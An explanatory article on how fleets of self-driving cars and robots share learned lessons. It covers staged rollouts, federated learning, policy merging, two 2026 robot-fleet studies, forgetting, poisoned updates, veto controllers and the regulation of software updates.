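A staged release gives an update to a few cars first and then to more. It limits the damage from frequent failures, but rare ones can go unnoticed in the early stages. The table gives the expected number of failures for two faulty updates if each car drives 500 hours a year.

| Stage | Hours driven | One failure per 100 hours | One failure per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
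| 100 cars for a week | 960 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 cars for four weeks | 38,500 | 385 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 cars for a week | 96,000 | 960 | 1 |

The first stage would expose the worse update within a day or so, but it would almost certainly miss the other one, which would go on to cause about 50 failures a year. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such failure requires about 300,000 hours, or three weeks with the update running on the whole fleet, which is already a full release.

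A silent trial can run in every car from the start, so it collects 96,000 hours a week without letting the new version cause a crash. Near misses also add information, because they are more common than crashes. Simulated tests help only if an engineer thinks of the right scene. In the school-bus case, that scene might need to combine a stopped bus, the new predictions and the feature for clearing the way.

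### What cars can pass on

An operator can share a lesson in several forms, from the raw recording to a finished controller.

| What the fleet shares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the incident | Each controller can learn from it separately | Large files, and someone has to judge what went wrong |
| Test based on the incident | Works for any type of controller | Covers only the variants that engineers include |
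| Map warning | Can reach every car quickly | Covers one place and goes out of date |
| Veto rule | Blocks the mistake whichever controller makes it | Its false vetoes affect the whole fleet |
| Changes to a network's weights | Recordings can stay in the car | Engineers cannot easily tell what has changed |
| Merged network | May combine several networks' skills | May lose skills that each network had |

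A new veto rule needs a trial even though it is meant to make driving safer. If it wrongly stops a car once in every 1,000 hours of driving, each owner will notice an unnecessary stop about every two years, but the fleet will make 5,000 of them a year.

**Federated learning** shares changes to the weights, which are the internal numbers that a network adjusts in training. Each car trains its own copy of the network on its own recordings and sends back only the changes. A central computer averages them and sends the result to every car:

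new weights = old weights + Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from car k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all cars. The method saves bandwidth and keeps street and passenger video in the car, but plain averaging dilutes rare lessons. Suppose 10,000 cars train on the same number of examples and only one has encountered a flooded road. If its training raises a weight by 1 and the other cars leave that weight unchanged, the average rises by only 0.0001. To keep the lesson, the operator has to find the flood recording and make it count more in training.

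**Policy merging** combines separately trained controllers into one, for example by averaging their weights. This can fail even when the controllers behave identically. Take a tiny network that calculates a steering correction from the car's position error e:

correction = c₁ × max(0, b₁ × e) + c₂ × max(0, b₂ × e)

| Network | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ | Correction when e = 2 | Correction when e = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
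| First | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks steer correctly, but they use their two internal units in the opposite order, so averaging their weights produces a network that never steers. Federated learning reduces this problem by starting every car from the same weights in each round. Separately trained networks don't share starting weights, so engineers would have to match their internal units before averaging. This may be impossible if the networks have different designs.

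### Two robot fleets

Recent experiments show that robots can improve greatly within hours by sharing experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. The robots worked for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience, including occasional corrections by people. A central computer updated the controller using both successes and failures, and sent the new version to every robot after every 50 training steps.

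A controller trained only on human demonstrations had an average score of 0.76 over eight tasks. Training on older recordings of successes and failures raised the average to 0.88, and the four hours on the robots raised it to 0.95. On the four tasks that took three to five minutes each, the live experience raised the average from 0.79 to 0.91.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used up to 96 robots on five tasks, with a separate controller for each task. People first taught the robots by demonstration and correction, then only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

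The method uses failed attempts to choose which successful ones to emphasise in training. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten closest matches in camera view and arm position, and trains more often on the actions from those moments. One robot's failure can therefore lead every robot to be trained more on another robot's successful actions.

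Yu and colleagues tested each controller 120 times on two robots that had contributed no experience. The results below are for packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

| Training | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | 79.2 |
| 96 robots | 98.3 |
| 16 robots | 86.7 |
| 16 robots, without the search for similar successes | 64.2 |
| 16 robots, new controller every 100 training steps | 75.0 |
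| 16 robots, new controller every 1,500 training steps | 80.0 |

The standard setting sent out a new controller every 500 steps. It beat sending one every 1,500 steps by eight attempts out of 120, a difference that could be chance. Without the search, the robots succeeded less often than before they started learning from one another. Training with only eight robots also left the controller worse than at the start, both on this task and on assembling a stool. Automatic learning can therefore make every robot in a fleet worse at the same time.

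Each robot trained for the same length of time, so a larger fleet collected more experience in total. The results do not show whether 96 robots learn more than 16 robots that work six times as long. The large fleet coped well with breakdowns. In a run of about eight hours, 22 robots had 30 faults between them, but the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its available robot time.

Both fleets tested new controllers on the robots during training. This is reasonable when a failure means a dropped phone and a person is there to reset the table. A car fleet could use the same learning methods in a data centre, but its failures are too serious for it to test each new version on the road.

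### Lost skills and poisoned lessons

A network that trains on new examples can lose old skills, because it uses the same weights for many purposes. Wang and colleagues used two common protections against this. They mixed older recordings into every stage of training, and during live learning they froze the large part of the controller that interprets images and instructions. They did not test the two protections separately, so we can't tell from their high scores how much each one contributed.

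A higher average score can hide a decline on one task. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one rival method, which learns from human corrections, raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85 but lowered the score for making tea from 0.64 to 0.60. A drop that small could be noise, but a fleet operator would want to investigate it before release and would miss it by checking only the average. Regression tests therefore need a result for each situation, with separate limits for the dangerous ones.

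Old experience can also drop out of the training data. Yu and colleagues' system trains on a rolling window of recent successes, which suits a task that robots repeat all day. A car fleet that encounters a particular danger five times a year could lose its only examples from a rolling window, so it should store rare incidents permanently.

**Poisoned contributions** teach the fleet something false, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose 99 cars each report that a weight should rise by 0.1, and a hacked car reports that it should fall by 100. The average is a fall of about 0.9, so one car has reversed the lesson from the other 99. The median is a rise of 0.1, so using it instead would keep the hacked car from changing the result.

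The median has a serious drawback for fleet learning, because it also discards a correct lesson from the only car that has encountered a flood. Engineers cannot tell a rare lesson from a false one by the numbers alone. They can do so more reliably by checking that the recording came from the car in question, comparing the car's sensor readings with one another and reproducing the event in a simulator. This is harder in federated learning if the recording never leaves the car.

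Accidental poisoning may be more common. If engineers had used the Michigan worker's answer as a training label, the fleet would have learned that a bus with its stop arm out did not count as one. In Yu and colleagues' system, an attempt that someone wrongly marks as a success becomes an example to imitate. A software crash could also pair one robot's action with an observation from a different process, and training would continue without an error message. The system prevents this by attaching an identity to each message and discarding data from failed processes.

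### Keeping the controllers in each car different

Fleet learning can undo the benefit of having several controllers in one car. If they all receive the same weights, they become copies, and a mistake in the update gets past all of them. Giving them the same new training data also makes them more alike, though to a lesser degree, as it does when peers learn from each other.

The most lasting remedy is to share the incident but train each controller separately. Each controller receives the recording from the school bus in the form its own sensors would have captured, and all must pass the same test. This costs more because the operator has to train and validate every controller. A wrong label can still reach all of them, so someone independent should check the labels for dangerous events.

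An operator can stagger updates by updating controller A throughout the fleet and leaving its peer B unchanged for a few weeks. Suppose the update makes A propose a dangerous action once in 100,000 hours, and the old version of B vetoes 99 per cent of these actions. In a fleet that runs 5 million hours a year, A would propose about 50 dangerous actions a year, and B would let through about one every two years. If B had the same fault, it could let through all 50 each year.

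In four weeks, the fleet would produce about four dangerous proposals, and nearly all of them would appear in the veto log. The chance of getting none is about 2 per cent, so engineers would probably find the fault before updating B. But if both controllers already had the same blind spot, B would not recognise the danger, and a longer wait would not help.

Staggering updates has drawbacks. Until B is updated, it lacks the new lesson, so it may veto A's improved behaviour or take over and repeat the old mistake. Engineers also need to test the combinations of versions that the car runs, and three controllers with two possible versions each can form eight. Staggering gives engineers time to find a fault, but it does not preserve independence by itself, because the protection ends once B receives the same weights.

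Engineers should also release changes to the veto separately from changes to the controllers, so that each new controller is tested against the same veto as the old one. If they update both at once and vetoes become rarer, they cannot easily tell whether the driving has improved or the veto has become less strict.

An operator can find false vetoes in a veto log, but not missed ones. The operator can therefore tighten a veto quickly after an incident, as long as the extra stops are safe, but should require much more evidence before relaxing it.

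### What the rules allow

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on systems that stop learning before they enter service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding guidance from 2024 covered only models that developers freeze before approval. In a roadmap from the same year, also non-binding, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" ones, which keep changing, and calls for treating the two differently.

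UN Regulation 156, which the European Union applies, requires car manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. They must track versions and determine whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need further approval before releasing it. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. This last requirement would not help with an update like Waymo's August release, which installed correctly but made the cars behave wrongly.

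The United States has no equivalent federal approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a safety defect appears. Waymo could therefore release both the faulty software and the repair without asking NHTSA first. Requiring approval might have given someone a chance to find the fault, but it could also have delayed the repair.

Under either system, a fleet can keep learning while each car runs a fixed version. The cars collect recordings, the operator trains new controllers in a data centre, and engineers test and number each version before release. Controllers that rewrote their own weights on the road would be much harder to regulate this way, because 10,000 cars could soon be running 10,000 different, untested versions.
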